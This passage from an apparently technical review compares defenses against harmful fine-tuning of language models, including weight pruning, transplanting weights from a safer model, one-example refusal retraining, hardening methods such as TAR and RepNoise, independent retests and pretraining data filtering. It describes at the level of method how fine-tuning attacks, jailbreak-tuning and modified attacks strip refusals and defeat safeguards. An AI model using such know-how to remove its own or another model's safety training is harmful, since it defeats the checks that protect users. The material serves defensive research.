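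All these methods have trouble when the same weight changes both improve the task and weaken safety. Suppose fine-tuning lowers one weight from 2.0 to 1.5, and this both improves task performance and weakens refusals. Averaging can only set the weight between these values. A rounded SOMF mask keeps either the whole change or none of it. Safe LoRA may leave the fine-tuned weight as it is, because a change that reverses alignment can pass its similarity test, and SafeMERGE can miss the change for the same reason. Safe Delta may drop the change and lose the task gain, or keep it and rely on the compensation vector to restore refusals through other weights.

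The results so far suggest that this conflict is not severe for ordinary tasks. Full merging erased half of Qwen-2.5's gain in math, but SafeMERGE preserved the whole gain, which would hardly be possible if math and refusals depended on the same changes throughout the network. But math problems and biomedical abstracts have little to do with harmful requests. A poison control center might train a model to answer blunt questions about lethal doses that the original model refused. Much of the change measured as damage on a safety test would then be what the center wanted the model to learn, and choosing other layers or weights would not separate the two.

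## Pruning harmful parameters and other small corrections

Merging and projection move a fine-tuned model back toward the aligned one. Other repairs change the fine-tuned weights less, by deleting some, replacing some, or training the model for a few more steps. Most take only minutes. Their success depends partly on whether harmful behavior comes from a small part of the network that a provider can change without disturbing the rest.

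### Deleting weights with Antidote

Antidote, not to be confused with AntiDote, comes from the Georgia Tech group behind Vaccine and Booster. Once a customer's fine-tuning run is finished, the provider passes a set of harmful questions and answers through the model and gives every weight a score:

hⱼ = |wⱼ| · (average of ‖Xⱼ‖ over the harmful examples)

Here wⱼ is the weight and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of the input it multiplies. Antidote prunes the model once, setting the fraction of weights with the highest scores on harmful text to zero, and the provider serves the result without further training. The score, called Wanda, comes from research on model compression, where developers delete the lowest-scoring weights to make a model smaller.

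The table shows how this works for four weights. The last two columns are for comparison only, since Antidote does not use ordinary text.

| Weight | Input size, harmful text | Score, harmful text | Input size, ordinary text | Score, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

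With a pruning ratio of 25%, Antidote deletes the weight of 1.0. It keeps the weight of −2.0, which is larger in magnitude, because that weight's input is weak. In this example, this is a poor choice, since the deleted weight also matters most for ordinary text. Deleting the weight of 0.5 would have harmed performance on ordinary text much less.

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples, 80% from SST2 and 20% harmful. They scored the weights on 2,000 other harmful examples.

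| Weights deleted | Harmful score | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.4% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 73.6% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 68.7% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 64.6% | 93.4% |
| 15% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 57.0% | 80.1% |

The paper gives 20% as the default ratio, but its main results match those it reports for 10%. A harmful score of 64.6% is still very high, partly because the model was never very safe. After fine-tuning on harmless SST2 data alone, it scored 52.3%, and 52.9% after pruning. Antidote therefore undid about half of the damage from the harmful examples. It did somewhat better with Gemma-7B, where the score fell from 80.9% to 59.4%.

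The main argument for Antidote is that its effectiveness depends less on how the customer's model was trained. Both hardening and defenses that act during fine-tuning tend to fail at high learning rates or after many passes over the data, whereas Antidote works only from the finished weights. On GSM8K's math problems, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ raised the harmful score from 64.4% to 77.3% with the fine-tuning-stage defense Lisa, but only from 65.6% to 68.8% with Antidote. Increasing the passes from 5 to 40 raised Lisa's score from 54.8% to 75.0%, while Antidote's fell from 66.8% to 63.6%.

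These results support the claim, although the harmful score holds steady at a high level. The repair also lowered math accuracy considerably, from 21.9% to 16.1% at the default settings, but it added only about two minutes to a process that took 1.7 hours.

### Transplanting weights from a safer model

Setting a weight to zero also discards whatever it did for the customer's task. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces the weight with a safer value. The name stands for neuron-level safety realignment, although the "neurons" are single entries in the LoRA matrices.

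The replacement values come from a safety reference model. To build it, Yi and colleagues take the LoRA weights W₀ after ordinary training on safe answers and Wₐ after a further round that rewards safe answers over harmful ones. They then compute

(1 + β)·Wₐ − β·W₀

With β at its default of 0.9, a weight that moved from 0.30 to 0.40 in the second round becomes 0.49. Like LoX, this method extends a change that safety training made.

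NLSR next identifies the entries that matter most for safety. It runs safety-related prompts and answers through the reference model, finds the main directions in each layer's outputs, and removes everything else from the layer's weights. The largest 20% of the remaining entries count as safety-critical. The method then compares these entries between the reference model and the customer's model in each layer. It selects layers to repair at random, with a higher chance for those where the entries differ more, and copies the reference values into their safety-critical entries. All other entries keep their values from the customer's training.

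The main tests used Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on 1,000 SST2 examples of which 1% to 30% were harmful. NLSR lowered the average harmful score from 61.1% to 22.8%, compared with 53.1% for Safe LoRA, and accuracy stayed at about 95%. On GSM8K with 5% harmful data, the harmful score fell from 53.2% to 15.4% while math accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.6%.

Yi and colleagues also tested whether it matters which entries are copied. On SST2 with 5% harmful data, the model scored 56.6% without repair. Copying randomly chosen entries from the reference model lowered this to 46.1%, and copying the ones NLSR selects lowered it to 20.4%. Copying any part of a safer model evidently helps somewhat, but most of the benefit comes from NLSR's selection.

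NLSR needs a well-aligned starting point. When the initial model had only ordinary training on safe answers, the method lowered the harmful score from 53.3% to just 46.6%. It was also weaker on Qwen2-7B, where the score fell from 56.3% to 36.4%.

### Undoing only the changes that oppose safety

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces IRR, which, unlike Safe LoRA, checks whether each fine-tuning change strengthens or reverses alignment. IRR first computes a safety vector in the same way as RESTA. A change becomes a candidate for removal if its sign is opposite to that of the corresponding entry in the safety vector.

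In RESTA's two-weight example, fine-tuning changed the weights by −0.5 and +0.8, and the safety vector was (0.8, −0.1). Both changes have the opposite sign to the safety vector, so if IRR used sign alone, it would undo both and erase the whole task gain. IRR therefore also estimates how much each weight matters for refusals, using the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to a harmful question. If the first weight matters far more, IRR can reset only that one, giving (2.0, 1.8), which restores the safety weight and keeps the task weight.

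The last step adjusts the remaining weights to make up for what the removal cost the task. When IRR removes a change Δᵢ, it adds to the other weights

−(Δᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) · (column i of H⁻¹)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Suppose Δᵢ is −0.5, [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is 2 and the entry for a neighboring weight is −1. The neighbor then moves by −0.25 and takes over part of the decrease that IRR removed. In principle this could bring back some of the harm too. Leaving the step out hurt results only slightly.

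Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless datasets. The table shows the task score and the average share of harmful answers on three sets of harmful questions.

| Task | Harmful answers, no repair | RESTA | IRR | Task score, no repair | RESTA | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 43.1 | 41.9 | 42.9 |
| Programming | 30.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 19.0 | 14.9 | 19.0 |
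| Chinese | 10.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 36.9 | 33.0 | 37.1 |

The two methods are about equally safe, but IRR has the advantage of barely changing task performance. Jailbreak prompts were harder to resist. They elicited harmful answers from the math model 64.8% of the time before repair and 20.4% after IRR, compared with 17.0% for the original chat model. When Wu and colleagues removed randomly chosen changes or ignored the signs, achieving the same gain in safety reduced task performance much more.

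### From random noise to a chosen perturbation

A much cruder correction is to add random noise to the fine-tuned model's weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Panacea* after seeing hardened models become unsafe with enough fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on math problems with 10% harmful data and added noise at several strengths. More noise reduced both harmful answers and math accuracy. At the highest strength, accuracy fell to 0.7%, so the model was too damaged for its low harmful score to mean much.

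Panacea replaces the noise with a perturbation aimed at the harmful behavior:

ε = ρ·∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖

where h is the loss on harmful answers and ρ sets the size of the step. If the gradient is (3, 4) and ρ is 1, the perturbation is (0.6, 0.8). This is the direction that makes harmful answers less probable fastest. Panacea recalculates ε at each step of the customer's fine-tuning and trains the weights to maximize

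λ·[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w)

where g is the loss on the customer's data. The bracket measures how much the perturbation raises the harmful loss. Training therefore looks for weights that do the task well and from which one small step disrupts harmful answers as much as possible. The provider takes that step at the end by adding the last ε. This is nearly the reverse of Booster, which makes a simulated harmful step less effective.

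The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a mixture of math problems and harmful data.

| Share of harmful examples | No repair | Antidote | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 45.8% | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| 15% | 56.2% | 32.7% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 67.0% | 35.3% | 34.8% |

Average math accuracy was 15.8% without repair, 16.3% with Antidote and 16.2% with Panacea. Antidote did much better here than in its own paper, probably because this model was safer to begin with. Tiansheng Huang is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent test of Antidote.

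Nearly all of the improvement comes from the last step. With 10% harmful data, the Panacea model scored 44.3% before the provider added ε and 20.1% afterward. Results varied a lot between models. For Gemma-2-9B-It, a chat model already safety-trained by its publisher, Panacea lowered the score from 54.4% to 15.6% and raised math accuracy from 77.0% to 80.3%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it lowered the score only from 47.2% to 35.7%, and math accuracy fell from 20.0% to 17.2%.

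Strengthening Panacea by making λ ten times larger reduced the harmful score for Llama-2-7B to 5.3% but cut math accuracy from 16.7% to 8.7%. Panacea also has to run during fine-tuning, computing two extra gradients at each step. A fine-tuning service can do this, but a company that already has a fine-tuned model would have to fine-tune it again.

### Retraining on one example

Brief retraining is the most familiar correction, and it may need very little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models by training them for ten passes on a single harmful question and its refusal, which amounts to about ten updates.

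The researchers searched 256 candidates for an example that would train the model to respond to harmful prompts as the aligned model does and to the customer's prompts as the fine-tuned model does. They chose a general question about getting past security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal, and used it in all the main experiments. A provider would therefore not have to repeat the search for every customer.

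The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The middle columns are for fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and the last two columns are for fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries.

| Model | Original | Harmful data, before repair | After repair | Summaries, before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
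| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

All three ended up safer than they were originally, and their summarization scores fell by at most 0.3 points. The repair took one or two minutes. It worked even when the harmful training data included the same security question with a harmful answer. The researchers used ten examples to repair GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on a database task, because OpenAI's service requires at least ten. The share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 12.4% to zero.

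The choice of example matters, though less than one might expect. In Llama-2-7B-Chat after harmful fine-tuning, each of three general refusals cut the share from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware cut it only to 16.4%. Adding more examples improved safety very little and began to hurt task performance.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by examining the gradient from a single refusal. In each of four models, the gradient's 20 largest directions accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size. These directions overlapped heavily with those of the average gradient over the whole candidate set. One general refusal therefore pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as hundreds would.

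In the Antidote experiments, the original safety training used 5,000 examples and 20 passes, so the model processed 100,000 examples, compared with ten in the short repair. The original training has to teach a model which requests to refuse, while the short repair seems to reactivate an ability that fine-tuning suppressed but did not erase. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples could restore refusals after harmless fine-tuning. There is no reason to expect one example to work on a model that never learned to refuse.

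The obvious risk is that the model learns to refuse too readily. It did not do badly on the customer's task or on general exams, so it had not started refusing everything. But those tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they could miss a milder change. Llama's drop below its original 1.5% is at least a hint that it had become more cautious.

### Whether harmful behavior is local enough to cut out

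Most of Antidote's benefit seems to come from deleting large, heavily used weights of any kind, although the paper describes the deleted weights as harmful parameters. Scoring the weights on harmful data gave an average harmful score of 67.4% after pruning, and scoring them on harmless data gave 68.5%. Ranking weights by size alone, with no data, gave 72.1%, while using 5,000 harmful examples gave 69.4%. Without pruning, the score was about 79% in the main experiments. Random noise similarly lowered the harmful score in the Panacea experiments.

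A more selective method gives better evidence that harmful behavior is local. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and keep the sign. This separates weights that help produce harmful answers from those that suppress them. They spare any weight that also matters for ordinary instructions. In the four-weight example, such a rule would spare the weight of 1.0 and delete the weight of 0.5.

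Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights made aligned models much less able to give harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that is at most about 80,000 weights, or one ten-thousandth of what Antidote deletes when set to delete 10%. Deleting random weights of similar size had no such effect. Deleting weights found using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, and these weights barely overlapped with those used for trivia questions. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the danger.

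*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) also traces harmful output to a narrow mechanism, consisting of the feed-forward blocks of late layers and a sparse set of final-layer neurons that act as a gate between answering and refusing.

The separation was imperfect, because Orgad and colleagues' pruned models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about personal finance. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so pruning had made the models less able to give such answers without removing most of the knowledge behind them. Orgad and colleagues pruned the models before any harmful fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether pruning so few parameters could repair a model that is already damaged.

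The main evidence against the locality of safety concerns directions in the weights rather than individual weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on data that was 80% math and 20% harmful. They then removed parts of the fine-tuning update that lay along the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights. Harmfulness and math ability fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen more if safety had its own directions.

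Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-3B raised its math accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Removing half of the directions lowered these to 65% and 1.69, which reversed two-thirds of the accuracy gain and a little over half of the increase in harmfulness. Using random directions instead gave 64% and 1.57, so targeting the alignment change had no clear advantage. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates and found that, in the aligned models, updates from math and from harmful data overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment change.

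A similar conflict appeared in the NLSR experiments, where repairing the safety-critical entries in layers 8 to 11 reduced harmful answers the most but also badly hurt accuracy on classifying news. The place to prune also differs between models. Panacea's perturbation was largest in the early layers of Llama-2-7B, the middle and final layers of Gemma-2-9B, and the last layers of Qwen2-7B.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A direction in a weight matrix combines thousands of weights, so a few individual weights could be specific to harmful answers even if every main direction also serves the task. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against Safe LoRA and similar projections than against IRR or NLSR, which select individual weights. The results from one-example retraining don't require safety to have its own directions either. Training on a refusal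 can change the weights along a few directions that the task also uses, and ten small updates may restore refusals before they reduce task performance much.

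## What independent tests found about hardened models

Most results so far come from the developers of each method or of a rival method. Developers choose the attacks, the settings and the safety test, so even an accurate result may hold only under those conditions. Outsiders have retested some hardening methods and found much less protection than the original papers reported. A few methods still helped when the fine-tuning was short and used little harmful data.

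### Repeating the tests of RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the hardened models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had released. RepNoise trains a model to turn its activations on harmful text into noise, and TAR trains it against simulated attacks. The researchers, from Princeton and Google, chose these methods because their papers clearly specify which attacks the methods are meant to resist. They used only attacks of those kinds, all of them fine-tuning. One of the researchers, Peter Henderson, had led the work on self-destructing models that TAR builds on, so not everyone in the group was an outsider.

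Qi and colleagues first tested RepNoise by running the developers' own code, changing only the order of the training examples. The original code used the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had reported their result correctly. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

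TAR had the same problem. Before any attack, the TAR model answered about 25% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, no better than guessing. According to the TAR preprint, two of three attacks recovered none of the lost knowledge, and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each passed 60%, not far below the 70.5% that Tamirisa and colleagues had measured for the undefended model. The repeated attacks ran for 1,000 steps, so their results contradict the preprint's claim about 5,000 steps but not the published paper's more modest claim.

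Averaging results over several runs can hide this weakness. An attack that succeeds in one run out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Changing the training code also weakened both defenses. Both groups of developers had written their own programs for the attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with the same data and settings, but used the standard fine-tuning program from Hugging Face. The RepNoise model then became as harmful as the undefended one, and the attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently. The programs differed in small ways, such as which parts of each example count toward the loss. A defense that depends on such details is of little use to a publisher, because most people who download the model will use the standard program.

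The attack on TAR succeeded every time after a slight change in the training settings that TAR's developers had not tested. Fine-tuning on the text that TAR is supposed to leave alone also restored much of the lost accuracy, so an honest user might bring the knowledge back by accident. In the runs where TAR had resisted the attack, the loss jumped during the first few steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that very large early updates had damaged the model. If so, TAR made fine-tuning unstable but did not remove the knowledge.

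A different prompt format was enough to reveal some of the knowledge in the first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released. WMDP is normally scored by giving the model a plain question and comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's ordinary chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers identify the chosen option from the full answer. Accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%. Meanwhile, Tamirisa and colleagues found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained many biology texts. They removed these and released a second model, whose accuracy stayed low in both formats. All the fine-tuning results above are for this second model.

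### What TAR costs in ability

Qi and colleagues measured about the same loss on MMLU as TAR's developers did, but far larger losses on other tests. The table compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the second TAR model before any attack.

| Test | No defense | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| MATH (competition math) | 20.4% | 4.2% |
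| BBH (hard reasoning) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful answers) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (harmful answers) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The damage probably doesn't show up on MMLU because the model only has to choose among four options. On tests where it had to write out a solution, it often produced nonsense. This makes TAR's resistance less impressive, since a publisher would not want to release a model that can barely do arithmetic.

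The last two rows show that TAR also weakened ordinary refusals. Hardening is itself further training, and Qi and colleagues suggest that it may have undone some of the model's earlier safety training. A publisher who used TAR to hide knowledge about weapons could therefore end up with a model more willing to help with fraud or harassment.

Fixing the first TAR model's data made the damage to answers about harmless biology worse. Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of the answers, meaning how unpredictable they were to GPT-2, a small language model. Garbled text has high perplexity. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second.

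Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim less and say exactly what they tested. They compare this to how safes are certified: a TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A hardening method could have a similar rating, such as resistance to a certain number of fine-tuning steps on harmless data.

### A wider search for the worst case

Qi and colleagues examined two methods closely. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested many more models and attacks, covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. They used one consistent procedure, which makes the results easier to compare. Two kinds of tampering were harmless fine-tuning, one using LoRA and one updating all the weights, and six were harmful fine-tuning. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs.

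Each fine-tuning score is the worst result from 40 configurations, excluding any that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. The attack on internal representations took too much compute to repeat 40 times, so its score comes from one configuration used in earlier research.

All 21 models failed badly against at least one attack, with a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, was usually the most damaging. One version of it produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning is simpler and was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

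Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that developers had hardened and released. Three used methods from earlier sections: TAR, circuit breakers (which push harmful activations away from their old directions) and CRL (which groups harmful activations together). The other two used ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is suppressed, and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed. Two of CRL's developers and one of LAT's worked on *TamperBench*, so its tests of these two methods are not independent.

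Only TAR clearly helped against deliberate attacks. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. After harmful attacks, it refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model and between about 9% and 13% for the other four hardened models. CRL's average score after harmful attacks was 0.85, the same as with no defense.

TAR's advantage again came with a large loss of ability. Before any attack, it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap was due to formatting, since the TAR model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers. But when a language model graded the full answers instead, TAR's score rose only to 24%. Some of the reduction in harm may come from this general loss of ability, although the higher refusal rate shows that it isn't the only cause.

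Larger undefended models did not resist harmful LoRA training better than smaller ones. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller search on two larger models, and the score was 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. They have not tested hardened models at the larger sizes.

### Rebuilding seven defenses

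A released model might do badly because of how its developers trained it, even if the method is sound. Hossain and colleagues therefore also implemented seven methods themselves and used them to harden Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They included TAR and CRL again and added five others:

- Booster, which makes a simulated harmful training step less effective.
- T-Vaccine, which trains refusals while disturbing selected layers.
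- SDD, which pairs harmful prompts with irrelevant answers.
- CTRL, which rewrites training answers so that the model finds them less surprising.
- RSN-Tune, which gives refusal training only to neurons that respond to harmful requests and matter little for other tasks.

They first checked each implementation in a narrower test, often one similar to the original paper's. The table compares the results of those checks with results on the full set of harmful attacks. Numbers between 0 and 1 are StrongREJECT scores.

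| Method | Narrow check, without → with defense | Average after the full set of harmful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | 0.18 → 0.03 | within 0.04 of no defense |
| CRL | jailbreak success 15% → 5% | within 0.04 of no defense |
| SDD | resisted fine-tuning on 10 examples | within 0.04 of no defense |
| RSN-Tune | no effect found | within 0.04 of no defense |
| CTRL | 0.58 → 0.37 | at least 0.70 on the Llama models |
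| T-Vaccine | 7% harmful answers with defense | at least 0.70 on the Llama models |
| TAR | 0.760 → 0.717 | 0.85 → 0.79 on one model, no effect on two |

The "within 0.04" results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The narrow checks make it unlikely that faulty code explains the failures. T-Vaccine, for example, did better in its check than in its own paper, where 15% of answers were harmful. The methods mostly worked under the conditions their developers had chosen but failed when Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging attack. The exception is RSN-Tune, which did not help in the check either, and the developers' own code gave the same result.

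Hardening with CTRL or T-Vaccine also cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores before any attack, from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing among ten options. Plain training on the same data did just as much damage as CTRL, so CTRL's rewriting does not seem to be the cause. T-Vaccine's original evaluation measured ability only after fine-tuning on a customer's task, so it could easily have missed such a loss.

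These tests used each paper's default settings, apart from a few changes. Hossain and colleagues raised SDD's learning rate because the original had little effect, and trained CTRL for fewer passes because the original number destroyed the model's other abilities. Settings developed on one model may not suit another, so a developer who tuned a defense for each model could get better results.

### Weaker attacks and harmless data

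Hossain and colleagues tested this possibility with Booster and a simplified version of TAR that simulates one step instead of 64. Because several methods were designed for weaker threats than the full test, the researchers created a weaker LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned each defense against the strongest attack of this kind, then searched again for attacks that would defeat the tuned defense.

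Tuned Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every score was at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

Tuning the settings also reduced the loss of general ability in most cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster's default settings lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14 points and the tuned settings by 8. An 8-point loss before the customer's fine-tuning begins is still hard to accept. Booster's developers had measured accuracy only on the customer's task, where the method seemed to cause no loss.

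The Qwen3-8B result is the best independent evidence that hardening can work. It matters most to fine-tuning services, which can limit users to attacks similar to the weakened one.

There is less evidence about harmless fine-tuning, although this is what most companies do. After the most damaging of the harmless runs, the released CRL model averaged 0.26 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. This gain is modest, and CRL's developers helped measure it. RSN-Tune, which is designed to protect safety during harmless fine-tuning, showed no benefit. These results may not carry over to companies' fine-tuning, because the harmless data was text from books and companies more often train on questions and answers.

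### Longer fine-tuning and unfamiliar data

In *Panacea*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with ordinary safety training, a Vaccine model and a RepNoise model on data that was 10% harmful. The loss on harmful answers started at a different level in each model but fell in all three as fine-tuning went on, and harmful answers became more frequent. The two hardened models got worse more slowly than the ordinary one.

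They also tested three hardening methods on Llama-2-7B in the same way as Panacea and Antidote, fine-tuning for about 2,000 steps on math problems and harmful data. The table gives the harmful scores.

| Share of harmful examples | Plain safety training | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 45.8% | 25.4% | 32.0% | 42.3% |
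| 15% | 56.2% | 40.3% | 42.9% | 60.7% |
| 20% | 67.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 69.3% |

Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster all helped when little of the data was harmful, but Booster did worse than plain safety training once the harmful share reached 15%. Average math accuracy was 15.8% with plain safety training, 13.6% with Vaccine, 15.3% with RepNoise and 17.3% with Booster. Results also varied between models. On Gemma2-9B with 10% harmful data, Booster lowered the harmful score from 37.8% to 26.4%, while RepNoise raised it to 48.7%. On Qwen2-7B, RepNoise raised the score from 12.5% to 33.6%.

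Tiansheng Huang helped develop Vaccine, Booster and Panacea, so Panacea's test is independent only for RepNoise, and even there it comes from the developers of a competing method. They had a reason to make hardening look weak because they were proposing a repair, but Huang had little reason to understate his own earlier methods.

The Booster result also depends heavily on the setup. When Antibody fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 math examples with the same 20% share of harmful data, Booster's harmful score was 9.1%, not 69.3%. The two papers used different safety data, and Panacea gave Booster only 1,000 harmful examples to train against, a fifth of the number in Booster's original paper. Chance also affects results. Akram and colleagues attributed the disagreement between two runs of their hybrid to not having fixed the random seed.

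RepNoise's own tests showed that harmful data from an unfamiliar source can defeat a defense. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that systematic tests with such data are lacking. Wang and colleagues ran a small test with 10% harmful data from another collection, and the share of harmful answers to AdvBench's requests was 84.8% after plain safety training, 81.5% with RepNoise and 73.7% with Vaccine. With 5% harmful data, Vaccine did much better, at 48.7% compared with 74.6% for plain safety training.

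### How many steps a safeguard survives

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed the published tests and estimated how much fine-tuning the best safeguards withstand. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other people run the attacks, the best safeguards withstand only around several hundred fine-tuning steps. Ordinary safety training and methods for removing knowledge usually fail within dozens of steps.

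The estimate is more credible because developers of TAR, circuit breakers, RepNoise and LAT helped write the review, and they would have preferred a higher number. The review also notes that methods that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent, as Qi and colleagues found with TAR.

"Several hundred steps" is only a rough measure, because a step can process 10 examples or 64, and a higher learning rate can defeat a defense such as TAR in far fewer steps. Even a defense that lasts for thousands of steps may not stop attackers, because Casper and colleagues estimate that such a run might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable harmful data may be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how much it slows attackers.

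*TamperTest* proposes measuring safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, rather than after a single chosen number of steps, and combining the results into one score for resistance. This would distinguish a model that loses its safeguards immediately from one that loses them gradually. Its first tests also revealed failures in existing defenses.

According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, some safeguards built to withstand harmful fine-tuning also failed when no fine-tuning was used.

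### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

All these methods try to suppress something the model has already learned, whereas filtering the pretraining data can stop the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining data. In a milder version, a classifier checked these flagged documents in the last stage of training and allowed some back in. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

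The developers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text related to biological threats. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not affect the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breakers.

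This is the strongest resistance any group has reported, but it comes from the developers' own tests, and the first outside test was less favorable. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the same models using questions from WMDP. The table shows accuracy after about 300 steps.

| Model | Questions used in the attack | Other questions |
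|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, standard attack | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, modified attack | 69.3% | 54.0% |

With the modified attack, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one and lost more than half of its advantage on the other questions. Rosati and colleagues also made the unfiltered model, which had seen all the hazardous text, learn more slowly than the filtered one. Slow learning therefore does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

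Their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that filtering may do little or nothing to prevent tampering. They ran each attack only three times, and the filtered model was still six points behind on new questions. Training on test questions may mainly teach a model how to answer that kind of question, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers. Domenic Rosati led the development of RepNoise, a competing approach. Still, developers can no longer rely on the figure of 10,000 steps without testing modified attacks.

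Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a text containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such a text. Filtering also requires training a new model from scratch, so it can't protect an existing one.

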